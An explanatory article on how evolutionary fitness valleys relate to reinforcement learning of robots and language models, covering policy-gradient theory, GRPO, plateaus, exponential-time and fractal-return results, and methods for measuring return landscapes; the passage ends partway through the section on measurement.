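# Rugged Reward Landscapes in Reinforcement Learning and the Problem of Crossing Valleys

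## Valleys, plateaus and noise: what the question is

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting it so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers use it to teach simulated robots to walk and language models to reason. Like natural selection, it improves a design in small steps and favours whatever does better at the moment. Either process can stall at a mediocre design if every route to a better one first makes performance worse. Evolutionary biologists have studied this problem since the 1930s, and much of its vocabulary comes from them.

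### The fitness valley

In a simple example, an organism has two genes, each with an original form and a mutant form. The original type has a fitness (reproductive success relative to its rivals) of 1. A mutation in either gene alone lowers fitness to 0.95, while both mutations together raise it to 1.1. If the two effects added up, the double mutant would have a fitness of 0.90. The difference is due to epistasis, which means that a mutation's effect depends on the state of another gene. Here each mutation lowers fitness by 0.05 on its own but raises it by 0.15 when the other is already present.

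A local peak is a genotype that no single mutation can improve. The original type and the double mutant are both local peaks, and the two single mutants form the fitness valley between them. Reciprocal sign epistasis occurs when each of two mutations is harmful alone but helpful in the presence of the other. Poelwijk, Tanase-Nicola and colleagues proved in *Reciprocal sign epistasis is a necessary condition for multi-peaked fitness landscapes* (2011) that a landscape cannot have more than one peak without it. Saona, Kondrashov and Khudiakova showed in *Relation Between the Number of Peaks and the Number of Reciprocal Sign Epistatic Interactions* (2022) that a landscape with *n* peaks contains at least *n* − 1 of these interactions. Reciprocal sign epistasis does not guarantee multiple peaks, however, because a third gene may open a path around the valley.

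The American geneticist Sewall Wright posed the general problem in 1932, when he asked how "the species may continually find its way from lower to higher peaks", in a passage quoted at the start of *A Critique of Sewall Wright's Shifting Balance Theory of Evolution* (Coyne, Barton and Turelli, 1997). Selection only pushes a population uphill, so Wright looked to chance. In a small population, gene frequencies change at random from one generation to the next, and these changes may occasionally carry the population down into a valley and far enough across for selection to push it up the other side.

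Crossing a valley can take a very long time, and the wait grows steeply with population size. For a valley with a 5% disadvantage, Rogers (2015), in *Can Evolution Cross Adaptive Valleys?*, gives an average wait of about a million generations in a population of 100 and about 10<sup>23</sup> generations in a population of 500. This increase follows from a formula that Coyne and colleagues derive from Wright's work. The rate of crossing is proportional to (W<sub>0</sub>/W<sub>1</sub>)<sup>2N</sup>, where W<sub>1</sub> is the population's mean fitness on the old peak, W<sub>0</sub> is its mean fitness at the lowest point of the crossing, and N is the number of individuals. With a ratio of 0.95, going from 100 to 500 individuals slows the crossing by a factor of about 10<sup>18</sup>, close to the gap between Rogers's rounded figures.

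Both waiting times assume a constant population size and an unchanging landscape, and relaxing either assumption can make them far shorter. For example, a change of environment can favour the intermediates for a while, and selection alone then carries the population across the valley. The peaks may also be connected by a ridge, a path of intermediates with no loss of fitness. Saona and colleagues point out that two peaks can look separate only because biologists have examined too few genes.

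The figure of 10<sup>23</sup> applies when the whole population has to drift downhill together, but large populations can cross a valley without doing so. *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) analyses this process, called stochastic tunnelling, in which a few unfit single mutants persist long enough for one of their descendants to acquire the second mutation. *Relaxed selection can speed the evolution of complex adaptations* (Draghi, Ogbunugafor and colleagues, 2024) breaks the rate into factors that are easy to apply to the two-gene example. With 100 million asexual individuals and a mutation rate of one in a million per gene, each generation produces 100 new carriers of the first mutation. Each carrier founds a line of about 20 individuals in total (one divided by the disadvantage of 0.05) before selection removes it. Each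 of those individuals has a one-in-a-million chance of the second mutation, and a double mutant has about a 9% chance of spreading. The product of these factors implies a wait of about 5,500 generations for a valley the same depth as the one in Rogers's table.

Researchers still disagree about how often valleys matter in nature. Rogers (2011), in *The Evidence for Evolution*, takes poor anatomical design as evidence that species do get stuck. In human males, the duct that carries sperm loops around the ureter instead of running directly, and undoing the loop would require a series of less fertile intermediates. He also describes a laboratory virus that did cross a valley, after experimenters repeatedly cut its population to a single individual. Coyne and colleagues accept that separate peaks exist but find little evidence that movement between them involves a temporary loss of fitness. More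 recent laboratory work, reviewed by Li, Majic and Westmann (2026) in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, suggests that a landscape can be rugged and still leave many high points accessible.

Ronald Fisher, Wright's opponent in this dispute, made an old argument that applies almost unchanged to machine learning. He thought true peaks would be rare in a landscape with many dimensions, because a peak has to fall away in every direction. The standard reply is that the number of candidate points also grows with the number of dimensions. Coyne and colleagues cite a model by Kauffman and Levin in which fitness values are random and the number of local peaks rises exponentially with the number of genes. Which side is right depends on how orderly the landscape is.

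### From fixed data to reward

For ordinary training of large neural networks, the evidence favours something like Fisher's view. Training on a fixed dataset adjusts a network's parameters, often billions of them, to reduce a loss, the average error on the examples. The gradient gives the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter, and each example supplies a target, so there is usually some direction to follow. Dauphin (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that the main obstacle in high dimensions is the saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions but still falls in others. Later researchers found that separately trained networks can often be joined by a continuous path of near-zero loss. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports a proof by Nguyen that, in sufficiently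 large networks of a common type, the set of parameter settings below any given loss is connected. However, *Model Merging* (2026) notes that a related result by Freeman and Bruna covers only the regimes they studied and is not a general theorem for deep networks.

Reinforcement learning replaces the fixed examples with the program's own attempts. The program follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. One complete sampled attempt is a rollout. The return of a policy is the total reward it earns on average over its rollouts, and the return landscape assigns such a value to every setting of the parameters. Training tries to climb this landscape, usually with some version of the policy gradient:

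$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

On the left, J(θ) is the return at parameters θ, and ∇<sub>θ</sub>J is the direction in which it rises fastest. The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over rollouts τ drawn from the current policy π<sub>θ</sub>. Inside the brackets, π<sub>θ</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>) is the probability that the policy assigned to the action a<sub>t</sub> it took in situation s<sub>t</sub>, and the gradient of its logarithm is the change in parameters that would make that action more likely. The advantage A<sub>t</sub> measures how much better than average the outcome was after the action. The update makes the action more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

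The formula never differentiates the reward, so the reward can come from a game score or a computer program that nobody could write as a smooth function. But the estimate is an average over the policy's own rollouts, so a behaviour that the policy never samples contributes nothing to the estimate, however high its reward would have been.

Much of the training of reasoning models uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. As Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolution Reasoner*, set it out, the model writes its reasoning and a final answer, a program compares the answer with the known solution, and the reward is typically 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The most common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of G rollouts for the same problem and scores each against the rest:

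$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)+\epsilon}$$

Here r<sub>i</sub> is the reward of rollout i, std is the standard deviation within the group, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Every token of a rollout gets the same advantage. With eight rollouts of which two are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong or all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the problem provides no learning signal on that step.

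How often a model succeeds at all therefore matters as much as how well it does on average. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. If attempts succeed independently with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@8 of about 8% and a pass@100 of about 63%. In practice, evaluators draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the share of subsets of size k that contain at least one correct attempt. This share is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. They then average over problems. Comparing a trained model's pass@k across values of k with that of its base model (the model before reinforcement learning) is one way to investigate whether training produced new abilities or only made existing ones more reliable.

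### Three obstacles

A reward landscape is rugged when small changes in the parameters cause large changes in return. For example, if any error in a balancing robot's controller doubles at each time step, a change of one part in a billion in some parameter becomes an error of order one after about thirty steps, and may determine whether the robot stays up or falls over. During training, gradient estimates vary greatly between batches of rollouts, and a small update sometimes wrecks a working policy. Smaller updates and averaging over more rollouts can help, but may not be enough.

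On a plateau the return hardly changes. Suppose a policy must enter a six-digit code and earns a reward of 1 for the correct code and 0 for all others. If it guesses uniformly, its return is one in a million, and the slope of the return in the parameter that controls how strongly it prefers the right code is about the same. The learner sees a long run of zeros. Its parameters stay where they are or wander with the noise, and nothing in the data distinguishes a good change from a bad one. More samples help here, roughly in proportion to their number, because a single success is enough to identify the right code. An evolving population crosses a plateau more easily than a valley, because mutations that don't affect fitness can accumulate freely. Weissman and colleagues find that large populations can cross even wide stretches remarkably quickly when the intermediates are close to neutral.

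A valley is a region of lower return between a policy and a better one, along the routes available to the learner. Suppose a model can add two habits to its solutions, checking an intermediate result and revising the work. Checking without revising wastes space, and revising without checking spoils correct work, but doing both improves the result. As with the genes, the return is 1 with neither habit, 0.95 with one alone and 1.1 with both. If the model adopts each habit independently with probability p, its return is 1 − 0.1p + 0.2p<sup>2</sup>, which falls until p reaches 25% and then rises. Two models that start with p at 20% and 30% both have a return of 0.988. Under the same training on the same reward, the model at 20% loses both habits and ends at 1, while the one at 30% acquires both and ends at 1.1.

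The run that ends at 1 looks normal. The gradient is clear, and the reward climbs smoothly and then levels off. The only sign that the run missed a higher peak is that two habits became rarer along the way. Extra samples don't help, because they only give a more accurate estimate of a slope that leads back to the lower peak.

These symptoms are easy to confuse. Dauphin observed that plateaus around saddle points can be mistaken for local minima, and a flat reward curve in reinforcement learning is at least as ambiguous. Shi and colleagues describe RLVR as struggling to escape "local optima" when the policy fails to sample a valid solution, which is a plateau in the terms used here. The remedies differ too. A hint or an easier version of the task can get a learner off a plateau, but a learner on the wrong side of a valley has to accept a drop in reward or start from somewhere else.

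### The surface and the learner

The task, the reward and the form of the policy determine the return landscape, and some of these obstacles are features of that landscape. Others arise because the learner can only estimate the landscape from samples. For example, if a policy solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, the landscape slopes upward towards success, and an exact calculation would show the slope. But a GRPO learner with groups of eight will get no correct rollout in about 1,249 of every 1,250 groups. Rogers's two populations are a similar example from biology, because they face the same valley but their waiting times differ by a factor of 10<sup>17</sup>.

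A learner can get stuck even on a surface without barriers. In ordinary neural network training, low-loss paths connect different solutions, yet noisy gradient descent rarely travels along them. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) attributes this to the landscape's curvature, which usually increases along the path away from a solution, so that random fluctuations tend to push the network back.

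Something similar can happen with the two habits. Language models choose each token in light of the earlier ones, so suppose the model revises only when it has checked. A ridge then exists, because the model could first learn to revise after checking while it hardly ever checks, which barely lowers its reward, and only then check more often. Suppose it starts by checking in 10% of its solutions and revising after 10% of those checks, with one adjustable parameter for each choice. If the learner followed the exact gradient in tiny steps, checking would fall to about 2.5% before revision became common enough to make it worthwhile, and then both would rise. If revision starts at 1% instead, checking falls below one in a trillion before it rises. This learner still crosses the valley in theory, but one that depends on samples would have stopped seeing any checks long before then.

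If a policy can raise the probability of the whole combination without raising that of its useless parts, it has no valley to cross, and a few sampled successes are enough. Coyne and colleagues describe a biological counterpart. Birds with medium-sized bills may be worse at cracking both small and large seeds, but a population whose average bill is medium can contain plenty of birds with small and large ones. Selection can then shift the average without lowering mean fitness. For a language model, much depends on whether the base model already produces the better behaviour occasionally, and on whether training can reinforce it separately from similar behaviours.

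Reasoning models might have little trouble crossing valleys, since they start from networks that have already learned from a wide range of human writing. Or they might face Wright's problem in full, because their rewards are sparse and some useful habits may reduce reward until other habits are in place. Theory gives some reason to take the comparison with evolution seriously. Policy gradients can provably take exponentially long on certain tasks, and in simple cases the average update follows the replicator equation, a standard model of natural selection. The question is whether training reasoning models by reward brings back the valley problem, and whether the resulting behaviours are therefore path dependent, meaning that the same reward leads to different results when the starting point or order of training changes.

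## What has been proved about the shape of the return

Theorists have proved that in small problems the return landscape has no valleys if the policy observes the full state and can set its behaviour in each state separately. These problems can still have plateaus so long that a learner given the exact gradient would need an astronomical time to cross them. In problems with continuous motion, the return can be too jagged to have a gradient.

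### Why small problems have no valleys

The superlevel set of a return landscape at height h contains all policies with a return of at least h. If water flooded the landscape to height h, this set would be the dry land. If a valley separates a low peak from a higher one, the two peaks are on different islands at some water level. If the superlevel set is connected at every level, the dry land always forms a single island, and a continuous path joins any two policies without the return dropping below that of the worse one.

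Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2023), in *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the superlevel sets are connected at every level for problems with finitely many states and actions. A state is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next. The theorem holds for any rewards, provided that every policy keeps returning to every state. In its first version, the policy is a table with separate action probabilities for each state.

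The proof constructs the path. Let μ<sub>π</sub>(s) be the share of time that policy π spends in state s in the long run. It then spends a share μ<sub>π</sub>(s)π(a | s) of its time taking action a in state s, and its average reward per step is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\mu_\pi(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)$$

The return is a complicated function of the policy but a simple weighted sum of these time shares. So the proof takes two policies π<sub>1</sub> and π<sub>2</sub>, blends their time shares in the proportions w and 1 − w, and works out which policy would produce the blend:

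$$\pi_w(a\mid s)=\frac{w\,\mu_{\pi_1}(s)\,\pi_1(a\mid s)+(1-w)\,\mu_{\pi_2}(s)\,\pi_2(a\mid s)}{w\,\mu_{\pi_1}(s)+(1-w)\,\mu_{\pi_2}(s)}$$

The return of this policy is exactly wJ(π<sub>1</sub>) + (1 − w)J(π<sub>2</sub>), so it changes linearly from J(π<sub>2</sub>) to J(π<sub>1</sub>) as w goes from 0 to 1. If π<sub>1</sub> is optimal and π<sub>2</sub> is not, the return rises all the way, and even a tiny step from π<sub>2</sub> along this path improves it. A policy that isn't optimal therefore can't be a local peak.

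The blend differs from a plain average of the two policies, because in each state it gives more weight to the policy that visits the state more often. Take the model from the previous section that can check and revise its work, with a return of 1 for neither habit and 1.1 for both. A blend of "neither" and "both" checks in a share w of its solutions, always revises after a check, and never revises otherwise, since only the second policy has any checks to follow up. Its return is 1 + 0.1w, which never dips. This is the ridge around the valley, and the theorem guarantees one in every finite problem of this kind. (Strictly, the policy that never checks breaks the assumption about returning to every state, but a tiny chance of checking repairs that.)

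The ridge disappears if the decision to revise can't depend on whether the model has checked. The two habits are then independent, as in the first version of the example, and the valley returns. Even if each habit has its own probability, the return falls to 0.9875 on the best route from neither habit to both. More generally, *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) describes how inferior local peaks can exist when a policy without memory has access to only part of the state, or when linear restrictions limit which policies are available. Zeng and colleagues point to a similar contrast in a classic control problem with linear dynamics, where the level sets are connected under full observation but not under partial observation.

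Their second theorem extends the result to neural network policies. The first layer must be at least twice as wide as the number of states, the later layers must become steadily narrower, and the nonlinear function between layers must be strictly monotonic and take every real value, as the common "leaky ReLU" does. A network this wide can adjust its behaviour in each state separately, so the path for tables still works. Zeng and colleagues concede that the width is impractical when there are many states. For a language model, a state is the text so far, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>50</sup> texts of ten tokens.

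Connectedness guarantees that a route exists, but a gradient learner may not take it. The formula for the route requires the better policy as an input, and the learner has only the local slope. Connectedness alone doesn't ensure that this slope is nonzero. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a surface shaped like a volcano. Its highest points form a ring and its superlevel sets are all connected, but the ground is level at the exact centre of the crater, so a learner that starts there and follows the slope will stay there.

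Finite problems have a second helpful property, which earlier researchers proved separately. Under mild conditions, the slope of the return is zero only at an optimal policy. Together the two properties rule out valleys and dead ends, but neither limits how long the climb takes.

### Plateaus under the exact gradient

Most policies, including language models, turn numbers into probabilities with the softmax function. The policy gives each action a number called a logit, exponentiates it, and divides by the sum over all actions. With two actions and a reward of 1 for the right one, the return is simply the probability p of choosing correctly. Fix the wrong action's logit and let θ be the logit of the right one. The slope of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), so a learner that follows the exact gradient raises θ at the rate p(1 − p). Each unit of θ in turn raises p by p(1 − p), which gives

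$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p^2(1-p)^2$$

The time this takes to get from a starting value p<sub>0</sub> to one half is

$$\frac{1}{p_0}-\frac{1}{1-p_0}+2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

For p<sub>0</sub> = 0.0001 it is about 10,017 units of time, and the learner's success rate is below 1% for 99% of that time. If both logits are free, learning is twice as fast. For small p<sub>0</sub> the first term dominates, so a behaviour that is ten times rarer takes about ten times longer to learn.

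Training on fixed examples behaves very differently. If a dataset supplies the right action and training maximises the logarithm of its probability, θ rises at the rate 1 − p, which is close to its maximum when p is tiny. The policy, the parameters and the starting point are the same in both cases:

| Starting probability | Time to reach 50% from reward | Time to reach 50% from examples |
|---|---|---|
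| 0.1 | 13 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 108 | 5.6 |
| 0.0001 | 10,017 | 10.2 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,027 | 14.8 |

With two actions, p at least rises from the start. With three, a mediocre action can delay progress towards the best one. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) compares two starting policies that both choose the worst action 94% of the time. When the best action starts at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy is close to optimal after 100 steps. When those two probabilities are swapped, the policy first moves towards the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 steps to move away from it.

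This happens because the gradient for each logit is the action's probability multiplied by its advantage. For example, if the three actions paid 1, 0.9 and 0.1, the first step from the bad start would raise the second-best action's logit more than four times as much as the best action's, because the second-best action is five times as likely and pays almost as much. Once the second-best action dominates, the average reward is close to 0.9, and the best action has a small probability and a small advantage. The return never falls, but after a quick rise it stays almost flat for thousands of steps.

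Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, describe how learning can get stuck near a policy that almost always takes one mediocre action, which they call self-trapping. Most of the other actions the policy samples may be worse and so have negative advantages. Lowering their probabilities mainly raises the probability of the action that already dominates, so the best action can become less likely at first. The paper's remedy weights each term of the gradient according to the action's advantage and how improbable the action was. Mei and Osband prove that the escape time grows only with the logarithm of the initial probability ratio for a limiting version of this rule in problems with a single state. A counterexample limits how far the theory extends, but the rule still recovered from bad starting points faster than the standard gradient in a test with a neural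 network that shared parameters across inputs.

### A problem that takes exponential time

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* proves that if softmax training starts from equal probabilities in a problem with only one state, the probability of the best of K actions never falls below 1/K. The remaining error then shrinks in proportion to 1/t. With many states, starting from equal probabilities does not guarantee this. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed a problem in which the learner nearly stops choosing the best action in one state after another before it learns to use it.

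A simplified version of their construction is a long chain of states. In each state the learner can stop and collect a reward of about 0.5, or move to a state lower down for no immediate reward. At the bottom of the chain, one choice gives a reward of about 1 and the other about −1. The best policy moves down every time and makes the right choice at the bottom, for a total of nearly 1.

The learner starts by choosing at random in every state. The bottom of the chain is then worth about 0 on average, so stopping is better than passing in all the states above it. The gradient therefore lowers the probability of passing in those states until the learner has learned how to act in the states lower down. By then the probability is so low that it takes a very long time to recover. The bottom also consists of many duplicate states, each of which the learner seldom visits, so even learning how to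 act there takes time proportional to the total number of states.

The delay compounds on the way up. Let t<sub>s</sub> be the number of steps until the value of state s passes about half of its best possible value. In the full construction there is a third action, which pays about 0.5 and only occasionally leads further down the chain. When the state two places below has learned to pass, the probability of passing in state s is at most on the order of 1/t<sub>s−2</sub>. The third action then takes over for a while and reduces it further, to about 1/t<sub>s−2</sub><sup>1.5</sup>. Recovery takes a time inversely proportional to this probability, as with two actions. Li and colleagues prove that

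$$t_s\;\gtrsim\;\sqrt{\eta}\,(1-\gamma)^2\;t_{s-2}^{\,1.5}$$

Here η is the step size. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, reduces the weight of a reward by a factor of γ for each step of delay, so rewards matter over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. Leaving the constants aside, if one state takes a million steps, the state two places up takes a billion, the next 30 trillion and the one after that about 10<sup>20</sup>. Over the whole chain, the number of steps before the average shortfall drops to 0.07 is at least

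$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal S|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

where |𝒮| is the number of states and c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub> are constants. The exponent itself doubles each time the horizon 1/(1 − γ) grows by a fixed amount. The theorem requires a discount factor above 0.96, a step size below (1 − γ)<sup>2</sup>/5 and a number of states at least proportional to (1 − γ)<sup>−6</sup>. None of the usual excuses for slow learning apply. The learner computes the gradient exactly, starts from an even policy, begins its attempts equally often in every state and never has more than three actions.

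Yet this landscape has no valley. Zeng and colleagues note that their theorem extends to discounted returns, so a route that never descends leads from the starting policy to the best one. The learner doesn't descend either, since with step sizes this small each update improves the return. It eventually reaches the optimum, as earlier researchers had proved softmax policy gradient always does in finite problems. But the early improvements come from learning to stop, which makes the better policy harder to reach. A learner that relied on samples would soon sample no passes in the upper states, and it would appear stuck on a local peak.

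Language models start with far better knowledge than a uniform policy, but in theory this doesn't remove the problem. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the probability of the best response can start at one in six or higher and still fall to almost zero while the average reward rises.

Theorists design worst cases like these to defeat one particular algorithm. The natural policy gradient, a variant that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the action probabilities, avoids this one. In the two-action problem it gives dp/dt = p(1 − p), so p rises from 0.0001 to one half in about 9 units of time. Li and colleagues report that the known upper bound on its number of steps doesn't depend on the number of states, which they see as favouring practical algorithms derived from it, such as PPO (proximal policy optimization).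 But the comparison assumes exact gradients, and a learner that works from rollouts must still wait for a first success.

### Returns that have no slope

In all the problems so far, the return is a smooth function of the parameters. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) showed that the return may not be smooth in control problems, where the state consists of continuous quantities such as angles and speeds. The argument uses two numbers, one measuring how fast small differences grow and the other how rough the return is.

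The first is the maximal Lyapunov exponent λ. If two copies of a system start a tiny distance apart, the distance between them after t steps is roughly e<sup>λt</sup> times the original. More precisely, λ is the long-run exponential growth rate in the limit of very small initial distances, along the direction of fastest growth. If an error doubles at each step, λ = ln 2, or about 0.69. Chaotic systems typically have a positive exponent.

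The second is the Hölder exponent α, which limits how much the return can change when the parameters change a little:

$$|J(\theta')-J(\theta)|\;\le\;C\,\|\theta'-\theta\|^{\alpha}$$

If α is 1, halving the size of a change halves the bound on its effect. Where the largest exponent that works is below 1, the return changes too abruptly to have a slope.

The two exponents are connected through the discount factor. A parameter change of size δ makes the system's path diverge from the original one, and the gap becomes as large as the system allows after about ln(1/δ)/λ steps. From then on, the rewards on the two paths have nothing to do with each other. Discounting has shrunk those later rewards by γ to the power of that number of steps, which equals δ<sup>−ln γ/λ</sup>. Wang and colleagues prove that if λ is greater than −ln γ, the return satisfies the inequality above with

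$$\alpha=\frac{-\ln\gamma}{\lambda}$$

The condition means differences grow faster than discounting shrinks them. At the common setting γ = 0.99, growth of just over 1% per step is enough. If differences double each step, α is about 0.0145, so making the parameter change a billion times smaller reduces the upper bound on its effect by only about a quarter.

The theorem limits how rough the return can be, but doesn't prove that any given return is that rough. If the reward is constant, for example, the return is perfectly smooth however chaotic the motion. But Wang and colleagues use a simple system to show that no better guarantee is possible in general. A point moves on the line from −1 to 1, its position doubles at each step until it hits an end, and the cost at each step is its distance from the centre. (They allow any growth factor above 1.) A point that starts exactly at the centre stays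 there and never incurs a cost. With γ = 0.99, a point that starts a billionth away has a total discounted cost of at least 73, out of a maximum of 100.

Wang and colleagues studied a small neural network controlling the acrobot, a chaotic double pendulum in which one rod swings from the end of another. They moved the network's parameters along a line in steps of about one ten-millionth and calculated the return at each point. The curve became more jagged as the discount factor γ increased, and at γ = 0.99 it had no visible slope. They estimated a Hölder exponent of about 0.43 at γ = 0.9. For a single pendulum, which isn't chaotic, the same procedure gave almost a straight line.

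Chaos depends on the controller as well as the machine. A policy that holds the double pendulum upright makes small differences die out, so the return near that policy can be smooth even if it is fractal elsewhere. The difficulty is reaching that policy from one that lets the pendulum swing wildly.

### Smoothing by randomness

Policy gradient methods nevertheless train controllers for chaotic systems, and Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, offer an explanation. During training, the policy usually adds random noise to its actions. In state s it draws the action from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ<sup>2</sup>. If Q(s, z) is the expected return after taking action z in state s, the learner in effect climbs

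$$L(\mu,\sigma^2)=\int Q(s,z)\,\frac{e^{-\|\mu-z\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{(2\pi\sigma^2)^{m/2}}\,dz$$

where m is the number of dimensions of the action. The value at μ is now an average of Q over nearby actions. For any σ above zero this function is smooth, even if Q is fractal, and the policy gradient estimates its slope. Mathematicians call such averaging mollification.

The equation also describes how heat spreads, with the mean action as position and the variance as time. Narrow ripples in Q fade much faster than wide ones, just as a metal bar loses its sharp hot and cold spots first. Noise with a standard deviation of half a ripple's wavelength reduces the ripple to less than 1% of its height, while a ripple with a wavelength of ten standard deviations keeps about 82%.

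The comparison with heat also implies that if Q is fixed and the learner can adjust both the mean and the variance in a single state, a policy that still has some randomness can't be at a strict local peak. A small change of the mean and a small reduction of the variance will raise the return, unless the surface is completely flat. The result doesn't extend to a whole task, because the improvements for different states may require opposite changes to the same parameters and cancel out. Wang and colleagues therefore stress that nothing guarantees a good final policy.

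Noise also changes the surface the learner climbs, so a peak much narrower than the noise disappears along with the ripples. Wang and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated drone that has two propellers and must stay level. The propellers have to push almost equally hard or the drone flips over, so the return has a narrow spike at the best policy. They calculated that policy with classical control theory and began training from it. After one round of updates the return collapsed, and it never recovered. The drone isn't chaotic, and the failure came entirely from the smoothing.

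Reducing the noise brings back the original surface, including its ripples. Most control tasks ultimately need a policy without randomness, so training has to move towards the rough surface at some point. In the heat comparison, reducing the noise corresponds to reconstructing the first moments of a cooling bar from its present temperature, where an arbitrarily small error in the data can leave the problem with no solution. By the uncertainty principle of harmonic analysis, no form of noise can be concentrated enough to preserve the original surface and also remove all of its fine ripples. The normal distribution already achieves the best possible balance between the two.

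So in practice, an intermediate amount of noise works best. Wang and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to stand with noise levels of 0.005, 0.05, 0.5 and 5, using five random seeds for each. Training was stable only at the two middle levels. They also trained a controller for the double pendulum, starting from an unstable policy that was close to a stable one. It learned to hold the pendulum upright within 50 rounds of updates, and the surface around the final policy was smooth.

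Smoothing can help or hinder a learner facing a valley. Noise wider than the valley averages it away, so the learner can cross. But if the better peak is as narrow as the drone's, the same noise averages away the peak too, and the learner has no reason to cross.

### What carries over to language models

The theorem about fractal returns doesn't apply to text. It requires infinitely long episodes and continuous states, while a language model chooses from a finite vocabulary and stops at a length limit. Wang and colleagues point out that a finite episode with differentiable dynamics has a smooth return. In control problems, that return can still be extremely steep if an error doubles at every step for 1,000 steps.

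A short calculation gives a much better limit for sampled text. Suppose that, whatever the text so far, an update moves at most a share δ of the probability from some next tokens to others. The update then has at most a Tδ chance of altering a response of T tokens, so the success rate changes by at most Tδ. With 10,000 tokens and a δ of one in a million, that is 1 percentage point. The effects add up instead of multiplying because random sampling smooths the return, much as noise does for a robot. The limit doesn't apply to a model that always picks its most probable token, since a tiny update can change which token that is. The limit also doesn't restrict the size of δ, which could be large for a given update in a network with billions of parameters, so the return can be mathematically smooth and still rugged in practice.

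The theorem about valleys fails for a different reason. A language model meets the condition of full observation, because it sees the whole text so far, but it uses the same parameters for every text. The route around a valley depends on changing behaviour in one state without affecting others, and an update that makes a model revise after checking may also make it revise when it hasn't checked. If these two behaviours always changed together, the model would be like one that can't tell whether it has checked, and it would face the valley with the pass at 0.9875. A large model can tell many situations apart, and its updates probably fall between changing each behaviour separately and changing both together. No theorem rules out valleys for networks of realistic size or shows that they are common.

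Policies with shared parameters also have plateaus. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) starts from the identity that, for any such policy, the gradient of an outcome's probability is that probability multiplied by a vector. If the slopes of the logits are bounded, the vector has a maximum length, G. For a single prompt with a success probability of p, exact gradient training then raises p at a rate of at most G<sup>2</sup>p<sup>2</sup>, which matches the two-action result except for the constant. Starting from p = 0.0001, it takes at least 9,998/G<sup>2</sup> units of time to reach one half.

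*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that, for any kind of reward, the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever the standard deviation of its reward is small. The same is true under PPO. For a reward of 0 or 1 and a success rate of one in 10,000, the standard deviation is 0.01. Optimisers such as Adam don't solve the problem, because they rescale the gradient for the whole batch together, so a prompt on a plateau still contributes almost nothing compared with the others. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) finds that, for a simplified linear language model rewarded only for its final outcome, getting well beyond what the base model can already produce may take a number of attempts exponential in the length of the response.

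The calculation with G treats each prompt in isolation. When prompts share parameters, training on easier problems may raise the success rate on a hard one before the model has ever solved it, which can't happen when each state has its own parameters. It may also lower that rate if the training reinforces habits that are useless on the hard problem.

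## Measurements of the return landscape in simulated robots and games

The theorems don't establish the shape of the return for networks of realistic size, so researchers have measured it around trained policies. Most of this work uses small networks that control simulated robots or play video games, because their rollouts take little compute.

### How to measure a landscape

A policy with thousands of parameters has a return landscape with thousands of dimensions, so any picture of it is a thin slice. The usual method starts from a trained policy with parameters θ, chooses two directions d<sub>1</sub> and d<sub>2</sub> in parameter space, and estimates

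$$J(\theta+a\,d_1+b\,d_2)$$

for a grid of values of a and b. At each grid point the experimenter loads the altered parameters, runs many rollouts and averages the reward. Random directions show the general surroundings of a policy. The gradient direction shows what lies ahead of the learner, and a line to another trained policy shows what lies between the two.

The length of a direction matters as well. In the most common type of network, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the output unchanged. A perturbation of fixed size is then small compared with one set of weights and large compared with the other, although both produce the same policy. To correct for this, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022), in *Cliff Diving*, borrowed a technique called filter normalisation from research on image classifiers. It rescales each unit's part of a random direction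 to the length of that unit's own weights:

$$d_{i,j}\;\leftarrow\;\frac{d_{i,j}}{\|d_{i,j}\|}\,\|\theta_{i,j}\|$$

Here i numbers the layers and j the units within a layer.

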